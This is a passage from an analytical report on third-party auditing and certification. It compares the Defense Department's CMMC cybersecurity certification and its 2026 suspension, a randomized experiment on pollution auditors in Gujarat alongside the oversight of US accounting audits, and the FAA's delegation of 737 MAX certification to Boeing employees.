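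The first phase required mainly self-assessments. The second, due on November 10, 2026, would have added outside assessments to contracts. Government assessments at Level 3 were to follow a year later.

Phasing spreads out early demand and gives assessment firms time to hire, because a company needs a certificate only when it bids for a contract that requires one. But it doesn't reduce the 2,222 assessments a month that the full program would need. It also encourages delay, since contractors gain little from paying for a certificate early and assessment firms have little reason to train staff before customers arrive.

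GAO reported in March 2026 that the department had not assessed and documented how it would cope if the private sector had too few assessors. Officials said such factors were outside the department's control. They believed they could manage the risk by waiving the assessment requirement.

GAO replied that waivers would not fix the underlying shortage and could defeat the purpose of the program if the department used them often. Under the department's own policy, waivers were also inappropriate for work that required contractors with security clearances. Their subcontractors would still need certificates, however long they had to wait. The department agreed to document the risks and plan for them.

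### The suspension

Four months later, on July 13, 2026, the department suspended the second phase. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", prohibitive costs and complex timelines, which she said were driving small businesses and new entrants out of defence work (MeriTalk, *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms*, 2026).

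Contracting officers had to remove outside and Level 3 assessments from current solicitations and existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). A September 3 memo made the pause binding. The 110 security requirements still apply, and the DoD CIO says the department will enforce them through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments".

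The second phase therefore did not begin on November 10, and the program's future is uncertain. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) notes that officials declined to rule out cancelling CMMC. In October a task force set out short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). One option was a narrower restart of the second phase, but Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* says the department had not approved any of the options.

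### Was there really a shortage?

The evidence on waiting times conflicts. Experts told Host that contractors faced long waits. But *The CMMC Pause is Not a Pass* (2026), by Magna5, a company that works with defence contractors on security, says that many assessment firms had had open capacity for months and that the bottleneck was contractors that were not ready for an assessment. GAO counted the assessors but did not measure how long companies waited for them.

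Both accounts could be true. Few companies apply while certification is optional, so some assessors sit idle, but tens of thousands may apply as the deadline approaches. Spare capacity in July 2026 is therefore poor evidence that there would have been enough assessors in November.

The suspension may make a future shortage worse, because assessment firms that trained staff for a deadline the department then removed will probably hesitate to do so again. For now, they still have customers. BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* (2026) reports that they were still scheduling and performing assessments.

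Part of the demand for certificates now comes from prime contractors, the companies that deal directly with the department and hire others to do some of the work. They can require certificates from their subcontractors, much as supermarkets require audits from food suppliers. Redspin, an assessment firm, surveyed contractors in summer 2026, after the suspension. Only 23.3 percent of prime contractors said they were relaxing their requirements, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026).

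Of all respondents, 78.2 percent were still working towards certification or already had it, while 20.3 percent had paused spending on it. Contractors that answer an assessor's survey may be keener on certification than most other contractors.

### What a certificate costs

Estimates of the cost of an outside assessment differ widely, largely because they count different things. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* cites the Defense Department's estimate of about $102,000 for a small company's first assessment. About $31,000 of this goes to the assessment firm, and the rest covers the company's own time, preparation and documents. *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal*, by the compliance software vendor PreVeil, puts the assessment alone at $30,000 to $50,000.

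The department left the security measures out of its cost estimate, reasoning that contractors should have had them in place for years. This is a reasonable way to estimate the cost of an audit, but a company that had wrongly declared itself compliant, or had misunderstood the requirements, now has to pay for both the measures and the audit.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency that supports small companies, estimates the cost at $593,800 for a small business that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. By these figures, about two-thirds of the cost would remain even without an outside assessor. Consistent with this, respondents to the task force often complained about software licences, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over what needed protection, and only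 some mentioned assessment fees.

Small companies have a stronger case on who bears the cost. They make up about three-quarters of the department's suppliers, and much of the work of preparing for an assessment does not shrink in proportion to company size. At a House hearing on November 18, Lyndon Lattie, head of the five-person company SmartCert, said he had received a quote of just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per employee, for preparation, an outside assessment and any fixes needed to pass.

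Allison Giddens, co-owner of a manufacturer in Georgia, told the same hearing she could not simply cut the sensitive parts out of engineering drawings before sending them to specialists such as heat treaters. She said the industry risks losing these suppliers' skills if they can't meet the requirements. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports both accounts.

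The department created CMMC because self-attestation had failed, but its current leaders have moved closer to the small companies' position. Davies told a conference in September that "compliance doesn't equal security" and that it shows only where a company stands at one point in time. This is true, but it applies at least as much to the self-assessments the department has kept. She said assessors had asked how the department would now prove that contractors follow its rules. According to DefenseScoop, she replied that the department still had to resolve this.

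### Certifying fewer companies

The companies at the hearing wanted the department to stop marking ordinary documents as controlled information, because one wrongly marked file can force a company to protect a whole system. They did not ask for weaker security. Lattie said the task force had also concluded that clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. Even if clearer marking cut that number from 80,000 to 40,000, assessors would need to complete 1,111 assessments a month, almost twice the high assumption.

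The *CMMC RFI Response* (2026) from Schellman, an assessment firm, proposes keeping the program but requiring less duplicate evidence. The Cyber AB also supports reducing duplicate documentation. Accepting evidence from other security audits would reduce the work in each assessment, so the same assessors could complete more assessments.

PreVeil would go further and let small companies assess themselves, keeping evidence that the government can audit, while larger companies would still need outside certificates. PreVeil sells software for preparing such evidence, but the arithmetic supports the idea. If three-quarters of the 80,000 companies are small, the other 20,000 would still need certificates, or 556 a month, which is just within the high assumption.

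PreVeil accepts that self-assessment fails without real consequences for false claims. The number of checks needed to deter false claims depends on how much a company can lose. If a company saves $300,000 by falsely claiming to comply and would pay $5 million if caught, lying is profitable unless the chance of being caught is above 6 percent. For 60,000 small companies, that means checking about 3,600 every three years, or 100 a month.

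But a five-person company probably can't pay $5 million. If the most it can lose is $1 million, the chance of being caught has to exceed 30 percent. The government would then need to check at least 500 small companies a month, which is almost as much work as certifying the 20,000 larger ones.

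## Who picks, pays and rechecks the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat and the inspection of accounting firms

Offshore oil companies, food suppliers and defence contractors choose and pay their own auditors, but none of those programs measured how much this changed what the auditors reported. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomized experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that measured this effect. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to change how polluting plants got their auditors, and had engineers measure the pollution again afterwards.

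### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court tried to make up for weak inspections by ordering plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The most polluting plants had to be audited by an engineering college or a similar institution. The next group, which the experiment covered, hired private audit firms.

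An audit team visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons. It measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, looked at how the plant controlled them and recommended improvements. The results went to the plant and the board.

The safeguards were strict on paper. Each team needed four members with degrees in specified subjects and had to renew its certification with the board every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

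Nobody involved thought the system worked. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants in the comparison group that reported a payment paid 24,000 rupees on average. Taking and analyzing all the samples at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, which means many auditors were probably skipping some of them.

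The board distrusted the reports and gave them only a cursory review. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the board did nothing with them. In 2010 the court refused and ordered the board to act on the reports, according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

### What the experiment changed

The researchers started with a list of 2,771 small and medium-sized plants with high pollution potential around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They picked 633 that seemed to need an audit and randomly assigned half of them to a new system. After removing plants that turned out to be ineligible, they had 233 plants in the new system and 240 in the old one. Most were textile factories.

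| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee per audit | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Back-checks | None that auditors expected | A random 20 percent of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | Added in the second year |

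For the back-checks, staff from engineering colleges visited the plant without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. They measured the same pollutants as the auditor, at the same places and with the same methods. The colleges were certified to audit only the most polluting plants, so they did not compete with the private firms for clients.

A 20 percent back-check rate is high. If an auditor falsifies the results of ten visits, there is an 89 percent chance that a back-check will cover at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At the 5 percent rate in the workload example at the start, the chance is 40 percent.

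In the first year, auditors knew that the board would use the back-checks for quality control, but their pay did not depend on the results until the second year. The researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant, scaled the differences to make them comparable across pollutants, and averaged them into one score. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

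Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of plants in the old system. The auditors there did not know their readings might be checked, and the board did not receive the results. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' emissions under both systems.

### Readings just below the limit

The false reports were easiest to see for suspended particulate matter, the fine particles and droplets in chimney smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit and that 73 percent were between 75 and 100 percent of it. The back-checks found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

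Readings can cluster below a limit without fraud. Plants may save money by cleaning their emissions just enough to comply, or officials may have set the limit at a level most plants already met. In either case, the back-checks would also have clustered below the limit, but they were widely spread.

The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a reading slightly under the limit without measuring anything. This would have saved them the cost of a sample, and such a reading probably attracted less attention than an unusually low one.

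Under the old system, 56 percent of back-check readings across all pollutants were within the limits. The share in the auditors' reports was 29 percentage points higher, so auditors passed roughly two-thirds of the readings that should have failed (29 of 44 percentage points).

The new system reduced this excess from 29 points to about 5, a fall of roughly 80 percent, but some false reporting continued. For particulate matter, auditors in the new system still reported 39 percent of plants in the band just below the limit, while the back-checks found 14 percent there.

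Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This is bad news for regulators that rely mainly on accreditation, because the board had certified these firms and they could report accurately when they had a reason to.

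One weakness is that around 30 percent of plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, and these plants may have been the dirtiest. The researchers reweighted the results so that the plants that did submit audits resembled the full sample, and the fall in false compliance reports was still large.

### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the plants. To compare the two systems, they excluded plants that were also part of a separate experiment on government inspections, which left about half of the readings. Pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The fall in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

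The fall was large in absolute terms, but pollution was also high. One measure was biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen wastewater will take from a river. At plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, the average was 191 milligrams per litre against a limit of 30, and one standard deviation was 203. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit itself, but the average plant would still be at almost five times that limit.

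Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest fifth or so of the readings, which helps explain why the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The plants with those readings had the most to fear from an honest report, since the board saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's utilities made up less than 10 percent of the board's responses when its own inspectors found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70 percent when the reading was over ten times the limit.

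The evidence on emissions is weaker than the evidence on reporting. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had reason to think the high readings were real, because these plants had poor records and their other samples were also bad.

The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They called these figures far from definitive. The cost figure included pollution control equipment but not the expense of running it.

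### Four changes in one package

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of the changes. Testing each change separately would have required several groups, and 473 plants were too few for that.

The researchers also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If a plant still chooses its auditor, back-checks deter leniency only weakly, because a reputation for it still brings in business. A higher fee without back-checks gives the auditor little reason to do more work. Random assignment stops the plant from shopping around for a lenient auditor, but an auditor whose fee does not cover the laboratory bill will still skip samples.

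There are some clues about the separate effects. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, the pollution levels they reported in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This suggests that the bonus worked, although something else could have changed at the same time. In the old system, auditors whose clients had recently been back-checked began to report more accurately, probably because they realized it could happen again.

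A regulator that adopts only one of these changes therefore can't count on an 80 percent fall in false reports. Back-checks are probably the easiest to add to an existing program, because companies can keep their auditors and go on paying them, but the experiment did not test back-checks under that arrangement. It also lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

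### More inspections or better-chosen ones

The same team tested the board's own inspections at about the same time. The study covered 960 plants in three districts, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the fieldwork. The researchers randomly chose 481 plants for extra inspections. Each of these was due at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each remaining quarter, or about three a year.

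Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that doubling inspections only slightly increased compliance. Some plants moved from just above the limit to just below it, but overall pollution did not fall much.

The researchers report in *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, their summary for Microeconomic Insights, that most plants had installed the required pollution controls, which worked well when the plants ran them. But running them costs money, and the average plant's pollution was not extreme enough for the board to punish it severely, so even with more visits it had little reason to run them.

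Inspectors also found no more plants at five or ten times the limit than in the comparison group, though the extra visits did lead them to many more at one or two times the limit. The board already knew about most of the worst polluters and was visiting them often.

The team then built a model of how the board chose its targets. When the board was free to choose, half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. In the team's simulations, the board's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

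This supports tiering, but the threefold difference comes from a model. The experiment tested only extra random visits, not targeted ones. The result also depends on what the regulator knows. The board could target well because its inspectors had some idea of which plants were dirty, whereas TSA ranked pipelines using data that were years old. Even the board knew little about most plants, since it had to judge a whole year from a couple of half-hour spot checks.

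Letting inspectors choose which plants to visit also has risks. They may avoid plants owned by friends or visit a plant to extract a bribe, and random selection makes both harder. In Gujarat, the value of inspectors' knowledge seems to have outweighed these risks.

In the two studies, random visits worked well as back-checks and badly as extra inspections. These results are compatible because back-checks test auditors, and an audit firm that can guess which plants the back-checkers will visit can report honestly there and falsify the rest. A regulator could sensibly use random back-checks to keep its auditors honest and send its own inspectors to the plants that look worst.

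### The reform of 2015

The board adopted much of the new system. 3ie, a nonprofit that funded the audit study, reports that the board's leaders approved changes in 2012 and that the revised scheme is dated January 2015. The scheme includes random assignment of auditors, a fee set in advance and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the experiment with prompting the reform.

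3ie does not mention paying auditors for accuracy among the changes, or say whether the fee comes from a central pool or directly from the plant. The source of the fee may not matter much, because a plant that has to pay a fixed fee to an auditor it did not choose has little influence over the report unless it also bribes the auditor.

India's National Clean Air Programme of 2018 encouraged other states to copy the scheme, and the US Environmental Protection Agency cited the study in guidance on independent verification. But as of October 2019, 3ie's account included no figures on false reports or emissions under the permanent scheme. The reform is good evidence that a regulator and an industry can accept random assignment, but it does not show that the experiment's results have lasted.

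### Company accounts: inspecting the auditor

In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. The largest of these markets is the audit of company accounts. McAllister notes that auditors who lacked independence contributed to the American savings and loan crisis and to the collapse of the energy company Enron in the early 2000s. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services.

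Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which let companies keep choosing their own auditors but put audit firms under a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB, a nonprofit corporation overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, decides which firms may audit companies listed in the United States, investigates those firms and can fine them.

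It also inspects them. The act requires it to inspect every firm that audits more than 100 listed companies each year, and firms that audit fewer at least every three years. This tiering by size lets inspectors reach the auditors of most large companies by visiting a few firms. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the working papers, question the audit team and judge whether it gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. They also examine how the firm controls the quality of its work.

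The system therefore has one of the changes tested in Gujarat, the recheck, without the others:

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | US listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The company |
| Who rechecks the work | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges | The PCAOB |
| What they recheck | Nothing, in practice | The pollution itself | Mainly the auditor's evidence |

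The last row matters because PCAOB inspectors mostly examine the auditor's work, whereas in a Gujarat back-check the colleges measured the same chimney again. Inspectors can therefore show that an auditor signed off without enough evidence, but the accounts may still have been correct. An auditor with complete papers may also have missed a fraud.

The share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies is also easy to misread when inspectors choose the riskier audits. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 audits are difficult and that 40 percent of these are deficient, compared with 10 percent of the other 900. The true rate is 13 percent, but inspectors who look at 80 difficult audits and 20 others will find a rate of about 34 percent. Choosing risky audits helps inspectors find problems, but the resulting rate is a poor guide to audits in general, and it can rise simply because inspectors get better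 at choosing.

It is harder to establish whether inspection makes company accounts more accurate, because nobody has a correct set to compare them with. The Gujarat researchers could compare each report with a second measurement. The auditors who became more accurate after a back-check offer some indirect support for inspection. Their clients still chose and paid them, so they are the closest match in the experiment to American accounting firms. But that evidence was tentative, and a smoke reading is much simpler to check than an accountant's judgement of what a loan is worth.

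Congress also considered making companies change auditors regularly. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour, but the act did not require it. The act did restrict the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. An auditor therefore has less to lose by upsetting a client, although the audit fee still depends on keeping the client.

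### What happens when the law creates the demand

Forcing companies to buy audits can also change the kind of audit they buy. Breuer, Le and Vetter studied this in the European Union, where limited-liability companies must have their accounts audited, but countries may exempt small private companies, meaning those that fall below two of three thresholds for assets, sales and employees. Countries have set these thresholds at different levels and changed them over time, so the researchers could compare markets with more and fewer compulsory audits.

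Some companies buy an audit even when the law doesn't require one, and larger companies do so more often. In a German sample, the requirement made companies above the thresholds 63 percentage points more likely to have an audit. But among audited companies, those just above the thresholds were much less likely to use one of the "Big 4" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) than those just below.

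Below the thresholds, companies get audited only if they want to, perhaps because they need to convince a lender. Above them, many companies get audited only because they have to, and these tend to look for the cheapest audit that meets the legal requirement. So this result doesn't mean that companies which already wanted an audit switched to a worse auditor.

When the share of companies that needed an audit rose by 10 percentage points, the number of audit firms rose by 7 percent and the average client became 5.8 percent smaller. The number of auditors also grew in Germany, while their average wage fell. The researchers take this as a sign that the new demand was mostly for cheaper, lower-quality work.

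They found no significant benefits for productivity, tax collection or the well-being of the companies and the people who deal with them, and the accounting industry benefited most.

Breuer and colleagues inferred quality from the size of audit firms and the pay of auditors; they did not measure errors directly. A small firm may do good work for a small client, and a cheap audit may still be better than none. But their finding fits the Gujarat market, where plants required to have an audit paid less for it than the measurements cost.

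The finding also points to a problem with the usual answer to a shortage of auditors, which is to wait for the market to grow. If the Defense Department had gone ahead with outside assessments for 80,000 contractors, new assessment firms would probably have appeared, and many of their clients would have wanted a certificate at the lowest price. Even if accreditation kept out unqualified firms, a company that saw the audit as a formality would have little reason to pay for a more careful one.

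### Reputation and liability

Client-paid auditing can still work if the auditor would lose more from a false report than it earns from the client. A false report could, for example, damage the auditor's reputation. A company that wants to borrow or sell shares needs an auditor whom investors believe, and will pay more for one. An accounting firm with thousands of clients would be foolish to risk losing them all to keep one. Some companies buy audits voluntarily, often from the most expensive firms, which suggests that this demand is real. Duflo and colleagues even found some evidence in Gujarat that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

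The other possible cost is liability, because investors who lose money after relying on false accounts can sue the auditor. Suppose an accounting firm expects to earn $20 million in profit from a client over ten years, and the client threatens to leave unless the firm approves false accounts. If the firm has a 5 percent chance of being caught and would then pay $300 million in damages, its expected loss is $15 million, so it gains by approving the accounts. If it would also lose other clients worth $200 million in profit, its expected loss rises to $25 million, so it does better by refusing.

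This protection is also fragile. In the example, if the chance of exposure falls from 5 to 3 percent, the expected loss is $15 million again and the firm is better off lying. Inspection can help both reputation and liability deter lying by making exposure more likely. The partner in charge of the audit may also have different incentives from the firm, because one big client can make that partner's career, while all the partners share the damage if a lie is exposed.

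Arthur Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms and had a great deal to lose, but its auditing of Enron still failed. Credit rating agencies depend just as heavily on reputation, and their record is also discouraging. Duflo and colleagues cite a study comparing ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues concluded that without oversight, even a market with a few large, well-known firms does not keep reporting reliable.

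Reputation and liability probably work better for company accounts than for pollution. Investors tend to discover false accounts eventually, when the company runs out of money, and those who lost money know whom to sue. A false pollution reading may never be discovered, because the smoke is gone the next day. Even if it is, people living nearby would struggle to prove that one auditor's report made them ill. Investors also read company accounts before they buy shares, while the main reader of a Gujarat audit was a regulator that had stopped taking the audits seriously.

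Small auditors have less to lose. A firm with total assets of $1 million can't pay more than that in damages, however much harm its report causes, unless it has insurance. The small firms that enter a market when audits become compulsory are therefore the least deterred by liability, and they have had little time to build a reputation.

Random assignment would suit company accounts less well than it suited the plants in Gujarat, because a financial auditor needs a long time to learn a large company's books, while a pollution auditor can measure an unfamiliar plant in a day. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year, which would spread the work of learning over several audits. The auditor would get to know the client better, but the client still could not dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome report.

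## Aircraft certification: company employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new aircraft design before an airline can fly it, and it delegates most of this work to the manufacturer. As a result, many of the people who approve a new airliner for the government are the manufacturer's own employees. This is almost the opposite of the Gujarat experiment, which took away the plants' power to choose and dismiss their auditors.

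Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA lets a manufacturer act on its behalf. The manufacturer selects employees to examine designs, witness tests and decide whether the results meet the safety rules. These employees must decide as the FAA would, but the company supervises them and sets their pay.

### Why the FAA delegates, and how much

The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do it too. The agency has a limited staff, and a manufacturer's engineers know their product better than any official. ODA was supposed to let the FAA hand over routine, low-risk approvals and concentrate on features that were new or critical to safety. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes these aims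 and cites FAA data showing that in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. That figure counts trivial and critical approvals equally, so it doesn't show how much of the important work the FAA kept.

Before Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA appointed individual engineers as its representatives, and each had a contact at the agency. The FAA created ODA in 2005 and had it fully in place in 2009. It let experienced companies appoint their own delegates. At Boeing, managers and advisers then stood between the delegates and the FAA's engineers, partly to reduce the number of questions reaching the agency. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the earlier representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check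 no longer existed.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees for about 1,500 delegates, according to an international review that the FAA commissioned after the 737 MAX crashes. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior. (The Transportation Department's inspector general counted 42 employees, including 23 engineers.) If the 24 engineers each worked 200 days a year and did nothing but oversee delegates, they could spend 3.2 days a year on each one. But they also had to do the certification work the FAA had not delegated, and the office had only two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft program.

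Without delegates, the FAA would have needed many more engineers. If each of the 1,500 delegates spent only a fifth of their time on FAA work, replacing them would have taken 300 full-time engineers, more than twelve times as many as the office had.

The office also struggled to use its few engineers well. In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA had no comprehensive way to work out how many staff it needed to oversee ODA. FAA inspectors often reported minor problems, such as paperwork errors, that had little to do with whether a critical system might fail.

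### How the 737 MAX software was approved

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in March 2019. The two accidents killed all 346 people on board.

Both aircraft had new flight control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

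Boeing had applied to certify the MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA first approved in 1967. This kind of review covers only the changes and whatever they affect. According to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021), the FAA relied on the manufacturer to say which changes were significant, and Boeing did not list MCAS among them.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. Insurance Journal (2020), citing the inspector general's timeline, reports that the FAA first reserved the right to review the MCAS software itself but late in the process handed final approval to Boeing. FAA engineers did not review the software in detail until after the Lion Air crash, and some of them did not fully understand how it worked until then.

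By then the software had changed. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more authority over the aircraft. According to the House committee, what the FAA knew about this depended on the office:

| FAA office | Its job | What it knew of the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing oversight office | Supervise the delegates and the certification plans | Nothing until after the Lion Air crash, because Boeing had not updated the plans or told the office |
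| Certification office in Seattle | Take part in flight tests | Its staff knew, because the redesign affected their tests, but did not tell the other offices |
| Aircraft evaluation group | Set pilot training requirements | Nothing until after the Lion Air crash; it had let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |

The failure was therefore partly the FAA's. Even if Boeing's delegates had told the agency more, the information might have stayed in one office.

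### What the delegates knew

Several Boeing delegates knew about problems with MCAS or had asked about them. In 2013, one delegate approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, "speed trim". Boeing staff had worried that calling it a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that those at the meeting had agreed to keep using the name MCAS, but the committee replied that the same meeting record limited the name to internal use.

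In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft, a delegate asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments but concluded that the behaviour did not really violate any requirement. Another delegate asked about the effect of false sensor readings, but colleagues largely dismissed this, and neither question reached the FAA.

Several delegates also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. This result cast doubt on Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. The delegates did not report it, because no rule specifically required them to.

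Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who reported false readings, these delegates kept quiet about real ones. Back-checks would have been less useful here because someone who repeated a delegate's work and checked only whether the design met the written requirements might well have reached the same answer.

The committee's report was written by one party and examined delegates at only one manufacturer, Boeing. But the findings of the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) agree with it on the main points. The OIG concluded in February 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not make the delegates independent enough.

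### Pressure from the employer

In a November 2016 Boeing survey of its delegates, 39 percent of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee put this more strongly in its list of findings, where it wrote that 39 percent had experienced such pressure. Two senior managers of the MAX program told the committee they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

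It is hard to show that this pressure affected the approval of MCAS. According to Insurance Journal, the inspector general found evidence of undue pressure on Boeing delegates while the FAA was certifying the MAX, but none of it related directly to work on that aircraft. The Department of Transportation OIG (2020) said only that such problems may have affected the certification.

A delegate's other duties can also create pressure and a conflict of interest, even if nobody threatens the delegate. A whistleblower told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to prepare General Electric engines to pass certain tests and then conduct the same tests for the FAA. In 2021 the inspector general found that the FAA still did not prevent delegates from having conflicting duties, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

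The FAA's penalties for undue pressure were small compared with Boeing's profits. In 2021 Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle two cases in which the agency alleged interference with delegates (Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*). Its gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion.

The FAA's own staff also felt pressure from industry. In a survey of its safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the aircraft certification service said outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond. But the House committee also describes cases in which senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, including one about the MAX's rudder cables.

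### What Congress changed in 2020

In October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, a new law had told the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions in a company's approved manual unless safety or the public interest required a limit. Congress repealed that instruction in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which also made these changes:

| Problem in the MAX case | What the law now requires | Remaining weakness |
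|---|---|---|
| Delegates had little direct contact with FAA engineers | Neither the company nor the FAA may forbid contact, and FAA advisors stay in touch with delegates at large manufacturers | Delegates are free to raise a concern, but this clause does not oblige them to |
| Boeing appointed its own delegates | The FAA approves each new delegate | The company still picks the candidates and pays them |
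| The FAA delegated MCAS without understanding it | The FAA must check the assumptions about pilots before it delegates findings on a critical feature | The FAA has to recognize that the feature is critical |
| Managers could put pressure on delegates | Interference is illegal, and supervisors can be fined personally | Delegates report interference to an office of the company, which investigates and informs the FAA |

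One of the stronger reforms requires the FAA to approve delegates. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, this applies to anyone selected since January 2022, and the FAA has 30 days to decide on each candidate. The agency can withdraw its approval at any time for any reason it considers appropriate. Delegates can appeal within the agency but not to a court. Before this reform, in a case that began in 1997, the FAA took more than three years to remove one representative whose work it distrusted.

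Approving delegates also takes few staff. If a tenth of Boeing's 1,500 delegates leave each year and the FAA spends two days on each replacement, the work takes 300 person-days a year, which is the workload of one and a half employees. Supervising the delegates afterwards takes far more staff. The law requires the FAA to audit each ODA only once every seven years, though it can do so more often.

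Besides threats, the ban on interference prohibits managers from assigning delegates work unrelated to certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. This restriction addresses conflicts like the one the General Electric whistleblower described.

Congress also added the missing duty to report, but placed it on the manufacturer. A company must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a command from the pilots, including how it might fail. This requirement would have covered MCAS, but the manufacturer could still fail to pass on a delegate's doubts about a system it had already disclosed.

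### Whether the reforms worked

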